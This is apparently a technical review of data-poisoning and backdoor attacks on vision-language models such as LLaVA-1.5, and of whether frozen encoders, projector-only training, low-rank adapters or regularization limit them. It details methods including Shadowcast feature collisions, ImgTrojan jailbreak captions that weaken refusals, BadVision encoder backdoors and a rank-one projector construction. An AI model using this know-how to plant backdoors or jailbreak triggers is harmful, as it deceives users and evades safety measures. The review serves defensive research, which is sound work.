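# Frozen encoders, low-rank adapters and regularization as protection against poisoned vision-language fine-tuning data

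## How vision-language models are fine-tuned and how their training data is poisoned

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a reply in a conversation. Developers usually build one by joining a network already trained on images to a language model. They then fine-tune the combined model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want it to do. Many of these examples come from the web or from datasets that strangers have uploaded. In data poisoning, an attacker adds samples to this data to try to change how the finished model behaves.

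Developers who fine-tune a model can update all of its weights or only some, let those weights change freely or limit how far they move, and add more data or use only what they have. They usually make these choices based on cost. But a poisoned sample can affect a model only through the weights that training changes, so restricting which weights change, and by how much, might also limit the poison's effect.

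### From image to answer in LLaVA-1.5

Much of the research on poisoned fine-tuning data uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its vision encoder is a CLIP model, trained on images and their captions, that turns a picture into numerical features. A small network called the projector maps these features into the space in which the language model represents words. Some papers call the projector the adapter or the connector. The language model is Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists 24 layers for the vision encoder, two for the projector and 32 for the 7-billion-parameter language model.

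One of the test pictures for LLaVA-1.5 shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow SUV in city traffic. A user asks for the color of the man's shirt in a single word. The vision encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. The projector then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for a token (a word or piece of a word), which is 5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The language model's embedding table converts the question into vectors of the same length. The model joins the two sequences end to end, processes them together and generates the answer, "Yellow", one token at a time.

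The language model gets all its information about the picture from those 576 vectors, so two pictures with nearly the same features are nearly identical inputs to everything downstream of the vision encoder, however different they look to a person.

Training adjusts the weights so that the desired answer becomes more probable. If the answer consists of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, its probability is

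p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product. Only the answer tokens count toward it, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper on the original LLaVA. That paper also set out the two training stages. In the first, only the projector learns, from pairs of images and captions, while the vision encoder and the language model stay frozen (their weights do not change). In the second, called visual instruction tuning, the projector and the language model both learn from questions and answers about images, and the vision encoder again stays frozen. For LLaVA-1.5 the first stage used 558,000 samples and the second 665,000.

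*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement as a minimal template for visual assistants, but further fine-tuning does not always train the same parts. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks, follows the second stage and calls it common practice. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) trains the projector and small low-rank adapters while keeping the language model's own weights frozen. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains only the projector and describes this as the typical way to adapt a model to a new task. There is therefore no single standard setting in which safety could be measured once and for all.

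These recipes differ, or could differ, in four choices. The trainer decides which parts of the model to update and which to freeze. For each updated part, the trainer chooses either full fine-tuning, which can change every weight independently, or a low-rank method such as LoRA, which restricts the change to a limited number of independent directions. The trainer can let the weights move freely away from the base model (the model before this round of fine-tuning) or add a penalty that grows with their distance from it. Finally, the trainer sets the share of clean data, either by mixing trusted samples into the suspect ones or by training on trusted samples afterwards.

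### Four kinds of poison

The most familiar kind of poisoned data pairs a visual trigger with a fixed phrase. For example, an attacker might paste a small checkered square into one corner of a bus photograph and replace the caption with "Greetings from the bus club". A model trained on enough samples like this will caption ordinary photographs correctly but write the greeting whenever the square appears. Behavior that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor. Yang and colleagues also tested two other kinds of trigger, a pattern blended across the whole picture and a warping too slight to notice. In two of their six attacks, the model added the phrase to its normal answer instead of replacing the answer.

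A person inspecting a feature-collision poison would see nothing wrong. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, made some for dashboard warning lights. Each image shows a low-fuel light and the text correctly describes one, but faint pixel changes give the image the features of a check-engine light. Training on these pairs links check-engine features to the low-fuel text. The model can then describe an ordinary photograph of a check-engine light as showing a low-fuel light, with no trigger added.

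A third kind of poison pairs an image with text that weakens the model's refusals. For example, a photograph of a lighthouse might be captioned in the training set with instructions for the model to drop its usual caution. The model learns to produce those instructions when asked to describe the photograph. A user can later show it the same photograph, ask for a description, and then make a request that the model would normally decline. The instructions are now part of the conversation, much as if the user had typed them. *ImgTrojan* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack, which is also a backdoor, with an unaltered photograph as the trigger.

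Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower a model's accuracy in general rather than produce a particular output. It requires enough training samples with wrong answers, such as "2" for a question asking how many giraffes are in a photograph of three. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, produced such samples in bulk by having GPT-4o write wrong answers. They were studying accidental errors in large datasets, but deliberately poisoned samples could look the same.

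These poisons work in different ways, which is a reason to doubt that any one training choice will stop them all. Some part of the model has to learn a new association between a visual detail and a phrase before it can respond to a checkered square. A feature collision uses a false resemblance that already exists in the features the vision encoder computes, so the encoder doesn't have to change. The lighthouse attack depends on the language model reproducing a long passage of text and then acting on it. Wrong giraffe counts work only when the training data contains many of them.

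### Who controls the training

The most important case for this report is an honest trainer using poisoned data. *CBV* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository, where other people download it and train on it. The attacker knows nothing about their models or training procedures. Xu and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can add samples but has no control during or after training.

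A stronger attacker does the fine-tuning and releases the finished model. In Yang and colleagues' version of this threat model, the attacker controls the data and the optimization but alters only the projector, because anyone could expose a tampered vision encoder or language model by comparing it with the public weights.

*BackdoorVLM* uses the training objective to distinguish attackers who can only supply data from those who run the training. The objective is a loss on the clean samples plus λ times a loss on the poisoned samples. An attacker who can only supply data has to accept λ = 1 and the same loss for both. An attacker who runs the training can choose λ and design a special loss for the poisoned samples, as some published attacks do.

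The remaining possibility is that someone poisoned the base model before fine-tuning. The model then already contains a backdoor when an honest person fine-tunes it, even if their data is clean.

The four choices can be tested directly only when an honest trainer uses poisoned data, because only then does the defender make them before the poison takes effect. An attacker who runs the training picks whatever settings suit the attack. Results from that threat model are still informative, but some more than others. If an attacker can plant a backdoor by training only the projector, then the projector can hold one, but poisoned data might not plant it under someone else's ordinary recipe. If the attacker fails, that is stronger evidence, because the attacker controlled the training. Results also carry over better for simple attacks than for elaborate ones. Patch and blending triggers need only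 poisoned samples, so their success rates should carry over fairly well if the poison rates are realistic, though Yang and colleagues chose theirs to make the attacks strong.

Experiments on an already poisoned base model show whether later training, such as follow-up tuning on clean data, removes a backdoor. They can also show protective methods helping a backdoor survive. Freezing a poisoned vision encoder preserves the poison, and penalizing distance from a poisoned base model keeps the weights close to it.

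### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. What counts as success depends on the attack. In the dashboard-light attack, the answer had to name the low-fuel light without mentioning the check-engine light. Tao and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether each response was harmful, and its labels agreed with human judgment 91% of the time. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) checks for a predefined word and reports one rate per image-question pair and another per attempt to set off the trigger. The same rate in two papers may therefore mean different things, so comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

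The poison count is the number of poisoned samples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. Some papers divide by the clean samples only, which changes the rate slightly. Xu and colleagues report 1.4% for 50 poisoned samples and 3,500 clean ones, and the paper on semantic manipulation reports 5%, which is about 4.8% of the whole set. Tao and colleagues poisoned 92 of 9,198 images, or 1%, but one of their tables misprints the rate as 0.01%.

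The poison rate can determine the outcome of a test. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger meant to make the model refuse worked on none of the triggered inputs at a poison rate of about 1% and on 99.3% of them at 5%. Both runs fully fine-tuned the language model and the projector. Any defense tested against that patch at the lower rate would have appeared completely effective, even if it did nothing.

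Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs. The usual measures are question-answering benchmarks such as VQAv2, GQA and VizWiz and, for captions, CIDEr, a score of how closely the model's captions match human ones. Clean performance should be reported alongside every attack success rate (ASR), because a training choice that blocks the poison by preventing all learning is useless.

Interpreting an ASR also requires a baseline, which is the score of a model fine-tuned the same way without the poison. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher uses 100 test images to compare two fine-tuning methods.

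| | Attacker's answer after clean tuning | Attacker's answer after poisoned tuning | Added by the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Low-rank adapters | 20 | 45 | 25 |

The poison changed the adapter-trained model two and a half times as much as the fully fine-tuned one, even though the adapter-trained model had a lower attack success rate (ASR), at 45% against 60%. Most of the 60% under full fine-tuning was unrelated to the poison.

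Real baselines can be as high as the invented one. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker wanted the model to describe playing video games as good for physical health. A model tuned only on clean data already did so for about half of the test images.

The untuned base model is a poor substitute for a cleanly tuned one as a baseline, because fine-tuning changes behavior even when every sample is clean. Tao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful responses to 21.6% of harmful requests before tuning and 8.8% after clean tuning. With one of their attacks, the rate was 28.1%, which is 6.5 points above the untuned model and 19.3 points above the cleanly tuned one. The second difference is the better estimate of the poison's effect. In *BackdoorVLM*, the row labeled "Clean" is the untuned model. LLaVA-1.5 scores 35.6% on the jailbreak test before any tuning and 32.3% after an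 attack with a patch trigger, so taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the poison made the model safer.

*BackdoorVLM* offers a partial check by also testing each poisoned model without the trigger. For that patch attack, the rate without the trigger was 26.1%, so the trigger accounts for about six points. This check cannot be used on feature collisions, which have no trigger to remove. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) offers another partial check by showing its triggers to a clean model to confirm that they do not cause the behavior on their own.

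Clean performance needs to be compared with the same baseline. In *BackdoorVLM*, the caption score of LLaVA-1.5 rises from 106 before tuning to about 126 after poisoned tuning, apparently mainly because the model picks up the format and style of the reference captions. The success of untargeted poisoning is measured by the drop in clean performance, and Gou and colleagues separated the effect of wrong answers from that of having fewer good samples. A model tuned on 100,000 clean samples averaged 61.7 across their benchmarks, and corrupting 60% of the answers lowered the average to 39.1. Another model, tuned on 40,000 clean samples alone, scored 59.3, so having fewer good samples accounted for 2.4 points of the drop and the wrong answers for the other 20.2.

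## Freezing the vision encoder

Poisoned data affects a model only by changing its weights, and a frozen vision encoder's weights don't change. The encoder therefore computes the same features from any given image after fine-tuning as before, so features that were sound remain sound. Freezing the encoder looks like a protection because a model with sound features should describe pictures correctly.

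Freezing the vision encoder keeps its features the same, whatever the training data contains. But the projector and the language model turn those features into an answer, and poisoned data can train these parts to give wrong answers even when the features are accurate. The features must also have been sound before fine-tuning, which a trainer who downloads an encoder usually assumes without checking.

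### Poison aimed at the encoder

The valid part of the argument matters because an encoder that learns from poisoned data is easy to corrupt. In *Semantic Shield*, Ishmam and Thomas (2024) trained a CLIP-like model, which has separate encoders for images and text, on COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. They used contrastive training, which moves each image's features toward those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The poisoned samples, 0.01% of the training set, were images with a trigger, each paired with a caption about the attacker's chosen category.

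Ishmam and Thomas then showed the model 100 images with the trigger and checked which caption it ranked first for each. With a small patch as the trigger, a caption from the attacker's category came first for 90.7% of the images on COCO and 92.0% on Flickr30k. With either of two triggers too faint for a person to notice, one came first every time. They also paired ordinary dog photographs with boat captions, without a trigger. This required more poisoned data (0.24% of COCO) and was less reliable, with the false match ranking first in 18% of tests and in the top ten in 82%. Poisoning hardly reduced performance on clean data. On COCO, the poisoned models ranked the right image in their top ten for 73.9% to 75.0% of captions, compared with 75.1% for a clean model.

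A frozen encoder cannot learn any of this. Ishmam and Thomas instead kept their encoders trainable but restricted what they could learn. In their defense, a language model lists visual details that go with each caption, such as paws or whiskers for a dog, and training penalizes the image encoder for attending to parts of the picture that match none of them. The patch attack's success rate fell to 0.9% on COCO and to zero on Flickr30k. The defense usually reduced performance only slightly, but in one Flickr30k setting the score for finding the right caption was 62.1%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

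Someone who is only adapting a finished encoder can get the same protection inside the encoder by freezing it, without needing a list of details or a way to tell poisoned samples from clean ones. The protection doesn't extend past the encoder's output, because fine-tuning a vision-language model on the same captioned images would still train whatever comes after the encoder.

### Why the later parts can still learn a trigger

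In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger worked on 99.3% of inputs even though the encoder was frozen. The encoder did not need to be trained on the patch, because the features of a general-purpose encoder already capture small details of all kinds.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) provide a rough measure of this in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. Their unpoisoned CLIP model correctly classified 62.0% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. When the photographs carried triggers that the model had never learned, accuracy fell to between 54.2% and 58.3%, depending on the trigger, because the triggers still moved the model's features enough to change some of its answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's huge, noisy web training data, which leads it to encode many details that any particular task doesn't need. In their tests,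 the features of a vision network trained only on ImageNet moved less under the same disturbances.

The projector and the language model can use anything that consistently changes the features as a cue. Freezing the encoder could therefore block a trigger only if the trigger barely changed the features, and an attacker with a copy of the encoder can check that in advance.

### How Shadowcast gets past a frozen encoder

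The dashboard-light poison that Xu and colleagues published in 2024 makes more direct use of the encoder. To make one poisoned image, the attacker takes a photograph of the concept the model should wrongly report, the low-fuel light (x_d), and a photograph of the concept to be misread, the check-engine light (x_o). An optimizer then searches for an image x_p that solves

min ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε

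where F is the vision encoder. The first expression is the distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the check-engine photograph. The second keeps every pixel within a small distance ε of the low-fuel photograph. The projector and the language model do not appear in the formula, and the attacker needs no access to them.

Let G be everything after the encoder F, so the model's answer to an image x is G(F(x)). Fine-tuning on the poisoned pair adjusts G until G(F(x_p)) describes a low-fuel light. Because F(x_p) is close to F(x_o), the same adjustment also changes G(F(x_o)), the answer for a genuine check-engine photograph. The encoder's features misrepresent only the poisoned training images. Its features for an ordinary check-engine photograph are as accurate as before, but G now produces the wrong answer from them.

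Xu and colleagues tested the attack on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They followed its official recipe, freezing the encoder and training low-rank adapters on the language model. They added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs to 3,500 clean images with detailed descriptions. They trained for one pass through the data and tested the model on 200 new photographs of each concept it was meant to misread.

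With about 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With about 50 or more, the model identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden in over 95% of the test photographs and a check-engine light as a low-fuel light in over 80%. The attack also worked when the question was phrased in ways that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Two other attacks were designed to make the model argue for a particular claim instead of giving a particular label. In one example, a poisoned model given a picture of a hamburger and fries described the food as healthy, citing fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Human raters found the poisoned models' answers about as coherent as before poisoning, though in the junk-food task the answers fit the pictures slightly less well.

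Poisoning barely changed the models' performance on clean inputs. With ten poisoned pairs in the data, the models scored about 56 on VizWiz and 59.6 on GQA in all four attacks, and Xu and colleagues found no meaningful gap from the cleanly tuned model at poison rates of up to 5.7%. A trainer who checked only these benchmarks would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, repeated the attack as a baseline for their own. Their poison linked photographs of golden retrievers to a caption about a cat, and it worked on 86% of new retriever photographs. When they matched the poison to randomly chosen images instead, it worked on 3.4% of ordinary photographs. This limits feature collisions, but freezing the encoder doesn't cause the limit. The poison changes G's output for one neighborhood of the feature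 space, so the poisoned images have to cluster there.

Several later attacks also keep the encoder frozen. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* uses almost the same recipe on LLaVA-1.6. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the language model in most of its experiments, training only the projector. *CBV* uses truthful captions, as Shadowcast does, but adds a trigger and uses an image generator to make the poisoned pictures look natural.

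Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, also used invisible image noise, in their case to poison preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They changed only the pixels, left every answer and ranking correct, and report success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DP^2-VL*, use such noise to protect a person's private photographs. The noise shifts the photographs' features so that a model fine-tuned on them learns little that carries over to unaltered photographs of the same person.

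### Whether a fixed encoder helps the attacker

Freezing the encoder may help an attacker who uses feature collisions. The attacker has to make the poison before training starts, using the encoder as it is then. A frozen encoder preserves the collision throughout training and in the finished model. If the encoder is trained too, the features of the poisoned image and the check-engine photograph can drift apart, and what the model learns about one may no longer carry over to the other.

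Training the encoder would also give the model a second way to fit the poisoned pair. The picture and the text already match, so the encoder could learn to ignore the noise and give the picture the features of a low-fuel light, which the rest of the model already describes correctly. With the encoder frozen, the model can fit the pair only by changing how G processes check-engine features.

It matters here that the encoder is both public and unchanging, but freezing only makes it unchanging. A trainer who updates the encoder still starts from public weights, and the attacker can still make poison against those. Jian and Yang do something similar, using the public starting weights of the whole model and estimating the effect of the victim's training from a single step. Their derivation doesn't require the encoder to stay the same, so training it might not stop their attack.

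A simple inequality shows how much the encoder would have to move to break a collision. If F′ is the encoder after fine-tuning, then

‖F′(x_p) − F′(x_o)‖ ≤ ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖ + ‖F′(x_p) − F(x_p)‖ + ‖F′(x_o) − F(x_o)‖

After training, the gap between the two images' features is at most the original gap plus the distances the two sets of features have moved. A short fine-tuning run that barely changes the encoder would therefore leave the collision nearly intact. Unfreezing the encoder could help only if training moved the features substantially and moved them differently for the two images.

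The closest experimental evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on poisoned images made with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, two vision-language models whose encoders differ from LLaVA's. These attacks were weaker overall than those made with LLaVA's own encoder, but they still generally worked. Success rose with the number of poisoned pairs in every combination of attack and model except the junk-food attack made with MiniGPT-v2.

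The drop supports the claim that a fixed encoder helps the attacker, since the poison worked best when the attacker and the trained model computed the same features. But the attacks still partly worked across different encoders, which is evidence against it. Two separately built encoders presumably differ much more than one encoder does before and after a short fine-tuning run, so if collisions partly carry over between encoders, many should survive fine-tuning. Collisions are also fairly robust to changes to the image. All four attacks remained effective when the training images were randomly resized and cropped, and three remained effective after JPEG compression.

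The claim that freezing the encoder helps a feature-collision attacker is an inference. Nobody seems to have published a direct test on vision-language models, which would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same poisoned data, one with the encoder frozen and one with it trainable, and compare each with a copy tuned on clean data. The reasoning is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown and could be small. There is much better evidence that freezing fails to stop the attack, because Xu and colleagues measured this directly.

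### An encoder that already contains a backdoor

Everything so far assumes that the encoder was sound when the trainer downloaded it. In Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack, the attacker changes the weights of a public encoder and publishes the result for others to build on. The method first finds a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, pulls the picture's features toward those of a chosen target image. It then adjusts the encoder so that the pattern does this reliably, while pictures without the pattern keep nearly the same features as before.

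A vision-language model built on this encoder inherits the backdoor even if none of its own training data is poisoned. LLaVA-1.5 with a backdoored CLIP encoder captioned 100% of triggered pictures with a description of the target image, on each of five datasets. MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, reached 98% to 99%. The same CLIP encoder also backdoored the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA with no further work by the attacker. On images without the trigger, LLaVA's benchmark scores fell by an average of 1.4 points.

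The false answers can be fluent and detailed because the language model still works normally but receives the wrong features. In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, the picture shows vehicles waiting at a red light. When asked whether the driver can keep going at the same speed, the backdoored model answers yes and describes a tree-lined road.

Testing the encoder before use might not reveal a backdoor. Liu and Zhang tried DECREE, a detection method that searches for small patterns that make an encoder's features cluster together. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, but the backdoored CLIP encoder scored 0.220, close to the clean encoder's 0.223.

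Freezing preserves such a backdoor, and training the encoder on clean data may not remove it either. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on 30,000 clean images for three passes, and the attack still worked 94.2% of the time on average. This is also indirect evidence about feature collisions, because it shows that a false resemblance can outlast a fair amount of encoder training. The evidence is weak, though, because a resemblance built into the weights may well be more durable than one that depends on noise in a few training images.

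Some backdoors fade when the parts of the model after a frozen encoder are retrained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of them poisoned. For five of the six, they then froze the image encoder and trained a new, very simple classifier on its features for clean photographs.

| Backdoor in CLIP | Attack success before | Attack success with a new classifier on the frozen encoder |
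|---|---|---|
| Visible patch (BadNet) | 82.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended pattern | 98.5% | 5.5% |
| Image-specific pattern (ISSBA) | 60.0% | 0.1% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 87.2% | 0.7% |
| Optimized trigger (BadCLIP) | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the first four rows, a classifier trained only on clean photographs evidently did not classify the encoder's response to the trigger as the target category. BadCLIP optimizes its trigger for models like CLIP, and the new classifier made no difference to that attack. The danger of a frozen, poisoned encoder therefore depends on the backdoor, and a trainer who doesn't know which one is present can't assume it is one of the weaker ones.

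Whether poisoned data alone can produce an encoder that misleads a vision-language model probably depends on what the attack has to achieve. Getting one category into a caption takes much less control over the features than reproducing the details of a particular picture. Zhang and colleagues put a backdoored CLIP encoder into the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and 95.1% of its captions for triggered images named the attacker's category. When Liu and Zhang tried two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP, however, the features of triggered images moved only slightly toward those of a chosen target image. Cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, rose by about 0.03 at most, and Liu and Zhang concluded that such attacks were too weak for their purpose.

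### Repairing the encoder without changing its weights

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy freezes the backdoored encoder's weights and adds trainable vectors, called visual prompts, to its later layers. The encoder processes these prompts together with the image, so its features change even though its weights do not. The prompts amount to 0.27% of CLIP's parameters, and Zhang and colleagues trained them on 16 clean, labeled photographs per category.

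Ordinary prompt tuning on clean photographs does little against a backdoor, since nothing in those photographs tells the prompts to suppress a trigger. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

L = L_CE + α L_FR

The first term, L_CE, falls as the model classifies the photographs more accurately. The second, L_FR, is weighted by α and is the average cosine similarity between the encoder's features with the prompts and its original features without them. Minimizing the sum pushes the features away from the originals, except where the old information helps to classify the photographs. Responding to a trigger never helps to classify clean photographs, so the encoder tends to lose that response.

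On ImageNet, this reduced BadCLIP's success rate from 99.8% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photographs rose from 61.3% to 61.8%. CleanCLIP, an earlier defense that retrains all the model's weights on clean pairs, reduced the attack's success rate only to 89.7%. The prompts also worked when the tuning photographs included none from the attacker's target category, holding the attack's success rate to 3.4%. This matters because a defender would not normally know the target.

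The results are less impressive in a vision-language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the repair reduced the attack's success from 95.1% to zero, but it also lowered caption quality. The model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human captions, was 7.65 with a clean encoder, 6.22 with the backdoored one and 4.51 after the repair. The repaired model's score is 41% below the clean model's, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of clean performance as preserved.

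Ordinary prompt tuning scored 4.64 and CleanCLIP 4.32, so all three repairs reduced performance by about the same amount. This suggests that pushing the features away from their old values may not be the main cause. The drop may occur because LLaVA's projector was trained on the original features but received altered ones. The prompts may also discard details that captions need but classification doesn't. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 16.8% after the repair.

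Losing those details may be acceptable for a model with one narrow task, but it seems a serious drawback for a general visual assistant, which has to answer questions about almost anything in a picture. Zhang and colleagues also tested the prompts only on six backdoors that came from poisoned training data, so it is unclear whether the repair would work on an encoder whose weights an attacker had edited directly, as in BadVision.

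## Training only the projector or only some language layers

When the vision encoder is frozen, poisoned data can still change the projector and the language model. A trainer can also freeze one of these, or freeze all but a few of the language model's layers. This saves memory and time, and it might also stop a poison that depends on changing the frozen parts.

Published results on training only the projector seem to conflict. In one experiment on LLaVA-1.5, a jailbreak backdoor mostly failed. In several 2026 experiments on the same model, ordinary trigger backdoors worked nearly every time. The attacks train the model to do quite different things, which probably explains much of the gap, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

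### A jailbreak backdoor with most of the model frozen

The first experiment used ImgTrojan, the attack that trains a model to associate a photograph with text that weakens its refusals. Tao and colleagues took a public set of photographs captioned by GPT-4V and replaced about 1% of the captions with one of two jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. One prompt presents requests as fiction, and the other gives the model a role that reverses its usual rules. The poisoned photographs have no mark in common.

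The attacker normally asks for a description before making the harmful request. Without that step, the attack's success rate falls from 83.5% to 20.3% for the role-play text and from 28.1% to 0.4% for the fiction text. Tao and colleagues kept only requests that at least one existing method could get an unpoisoned model to answer, so all these rates apply to fairly easy requests.

Those figures come from standard training, which updates the projector and all the language layers. Tao and colleagues then repeated the poisoning, training only one part of the model at a time. The last column gives the BLEU scores on ordinary photographs, first for the fiction model and then for the role-play model.

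| Parts trained | ASR, fiction text | ASR, role-play text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector and all language layers | 28.1% | 83.5% | 6.5 / 6.8 |
| Projector only | 8.8% | 22.3% | 6.1 / 6.3 |
| First four language layers | 14.3% | 44.7% | 5.8 / 5.7 |
| Middle four language layers | 62.7% | 65.2% | 6.2 / 6.1 |
| Last four language layers | 31.6% | 44.9% | 6.4 / 6.2 |
| Standard training, clean data | 8.8% | 8.8% | 6.8 |

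With the fiction text, the projector-only model gave harmful answers no more often than a model trained on clean data, even though it had learned from the ordinary captions. Its BLEU score was 6.1, close to the clean model's 6.8 and far above the untuned model's 1.9.

The 22.3% for the role-play text is harder to interpret. It is 13.5 points above the clean model's rate, but the clean model's language layers were also trained, which lowered its rate of harmful answers from 21.6% to 8.8%. The results don't include the proper comparison, a model with only its projector trained on clean data. If such a model gave harmful answers as often as the untuned one, the poison added only 0.7 points.

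The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the judge. ChatGPT labeled 21.6% of the untuned model's answers harmful, while Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, labeled only 0.9% harmful. A ChatGPT score of around 20% may therefore reflect very little real harm.

Training only a few language layers gave no comparable protection. Training just the middle four layers, an eighth of the language model, more than doubled the success of the fiction text. Tao and colleagues conclude that the backdoor forms mainly in the middle and later layers. That conclusion is less certain than the contrast with the projector, because the two judges disagreed by 39 points on the standard role-play model (83.5% against 44.6%), more than most of the gaps between layer groups. Tao and colleagues used low-rank adapters to save computation, so the results may not carry over exactly to full fine-tuning of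 the same layers.

### Ordinary triggers in the projector alone

The 2026 experiments used more familiar backdoors, in which a trigger in the picture makes the model write a fixed phrase. Three studies ran the same six attacks on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, training only the projector: *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, one by Yang and colleagues, and *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The table gives the range of their results on COCO captions.

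| Attack | ASR across the three papers |
|---|---|
| BadNet (visible patch) | 99.4–100% |
| Blended (pattern across the picture) | 95.4–99.9% |
| ISSBA (invisible, specific to each image) | 97.2–98.6% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 92.4–99.5% |
| TrojVLM (patch, phrase inserted into the caption) | 93.5–100% |
| VLOOD (patch, phrase inserted into the caption) | 81.6–100% |

In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack*, all six attacks succeeded at least 98.6% of the time, and the models still captioned ordinary pictures well, with CIDEr scores between 138 and 140. On VQAv2 questions, the same attacks succeeded 98.1% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions was about 76%. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model that feeds image information into several language layers. Training only the parts that connect its encoder to its language model gave attack success rates of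 91% to 99%.

The three papers behind these results share two authors, Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng. The results cover two kinds of attacker. BadNet, Blended, ISSBA and WaNet need only poisoned samples, while TrojVLM and VLOOD normally also use extra loss terms that only someone running the training can add.

Yang and colleagues also used a lot of poison. They started with a poisoning rate of 10%, but this made the attack too weak in six of their 24 combinations of attack, model and task, so they raised the rate to between 15% and 30% for those six. The projector can therefore learn these backdoors, but not always easily.

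*ProjLens* (2026), from a separate group, reached similar results with 10% poisoned data and four different targets. Noise across the picture made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer 91.8% of the time. A small green patch made it add a fixed sentence to its captions 98.3% of the time, and a prohibition sign made it describe a pink elephant in the sky 97.0% of the time. Redrawing the picture as an oil painting produced a jailbreak response 82.0% of the time.

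That last result may not contradict ImgTrojan, even though training the projector alone produced a jailbreak backdoor, because the attack seems to have required a simpler change to the model. *ProjLens* counted a success when the model produced the attacker's chosen output, which began with a fixed sentence agreeing to the request. The untuned model already gave harmful answers to 75% of the test requests but never produced this output, so the measure must have depended largely on the fixed opening.

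After poisoned training, the same model gave harmless answers to 99.2% of requests without the trigger, up from 25%. The projector had apparently learned to control whether the frozen language model refused. The attack also lowered accuracy on POPE, a test of whether a model invents objects in pictures, from 80.2% to 62.5%, while the other three attacks changed it by two points at most.

Two of the refusal attacks in *ProjLens* failed. A patch 7 pixels wide worked 1.5% of the time, and faint noise in a square 14 pixels wide worked 7.65% of the time. *ProjLens* trained a small classifier to tell triggered pictures from ordinary ones using the poisoned projector's output, and the classifier did poorly on both failed triggers. *ProjLens* takes this to mean that a backdoor needs a trigger the projector can separate from the rest of the picture. That is plausible, but the classifier was applied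 only to projectors after training, so the poor separation could equally be a result of the failure. *ProjLens* also did not test the same weak triggers with the language model trainable, so its results don't show whether freezing the language model helped.

### How a small change can hold a backdoor

A simplified example shows how little the projector has to learn. Suppose that the projector is a single matrix W, which turns an image feature x into an input Wx for the language model. Let t be a direction of length 1 that the trigger adds to the features, and let v be a shift in the language model's input that leads it to write the attacker's phrase. Poisoned training can plant the backdoor by changing the projector to

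W′ = W + v tᵀ

The added matrix has rank one, which means that it responds to only one direction in its input. For any feature x, the new output is

W′x = Wx + v(tᵀx)

where tᵀx is the amount of t in x. With t = (0, 0, 1) and v = (4, −2), three inputs give the following results.

| Image feature x | tᵀx | Change in the projector's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture, (3, 5, 0) | 0 | None |
| Same picture with the trigger, (3, 5, 1) | 1 | (4, −2), or v |
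| Another ordinary picture, (3, 5, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.4, −0.2), or 0.1v |

The first picture's features are orthogonal to t, so the change has no effect on them. This is how a poisoned projector can keep its clean performance. The third picture's features contain a little of t, so a tenth of the shift appears in its output. This does no visible harm as long as it takes much more than 0.1v to make the language model start writing the phrase.

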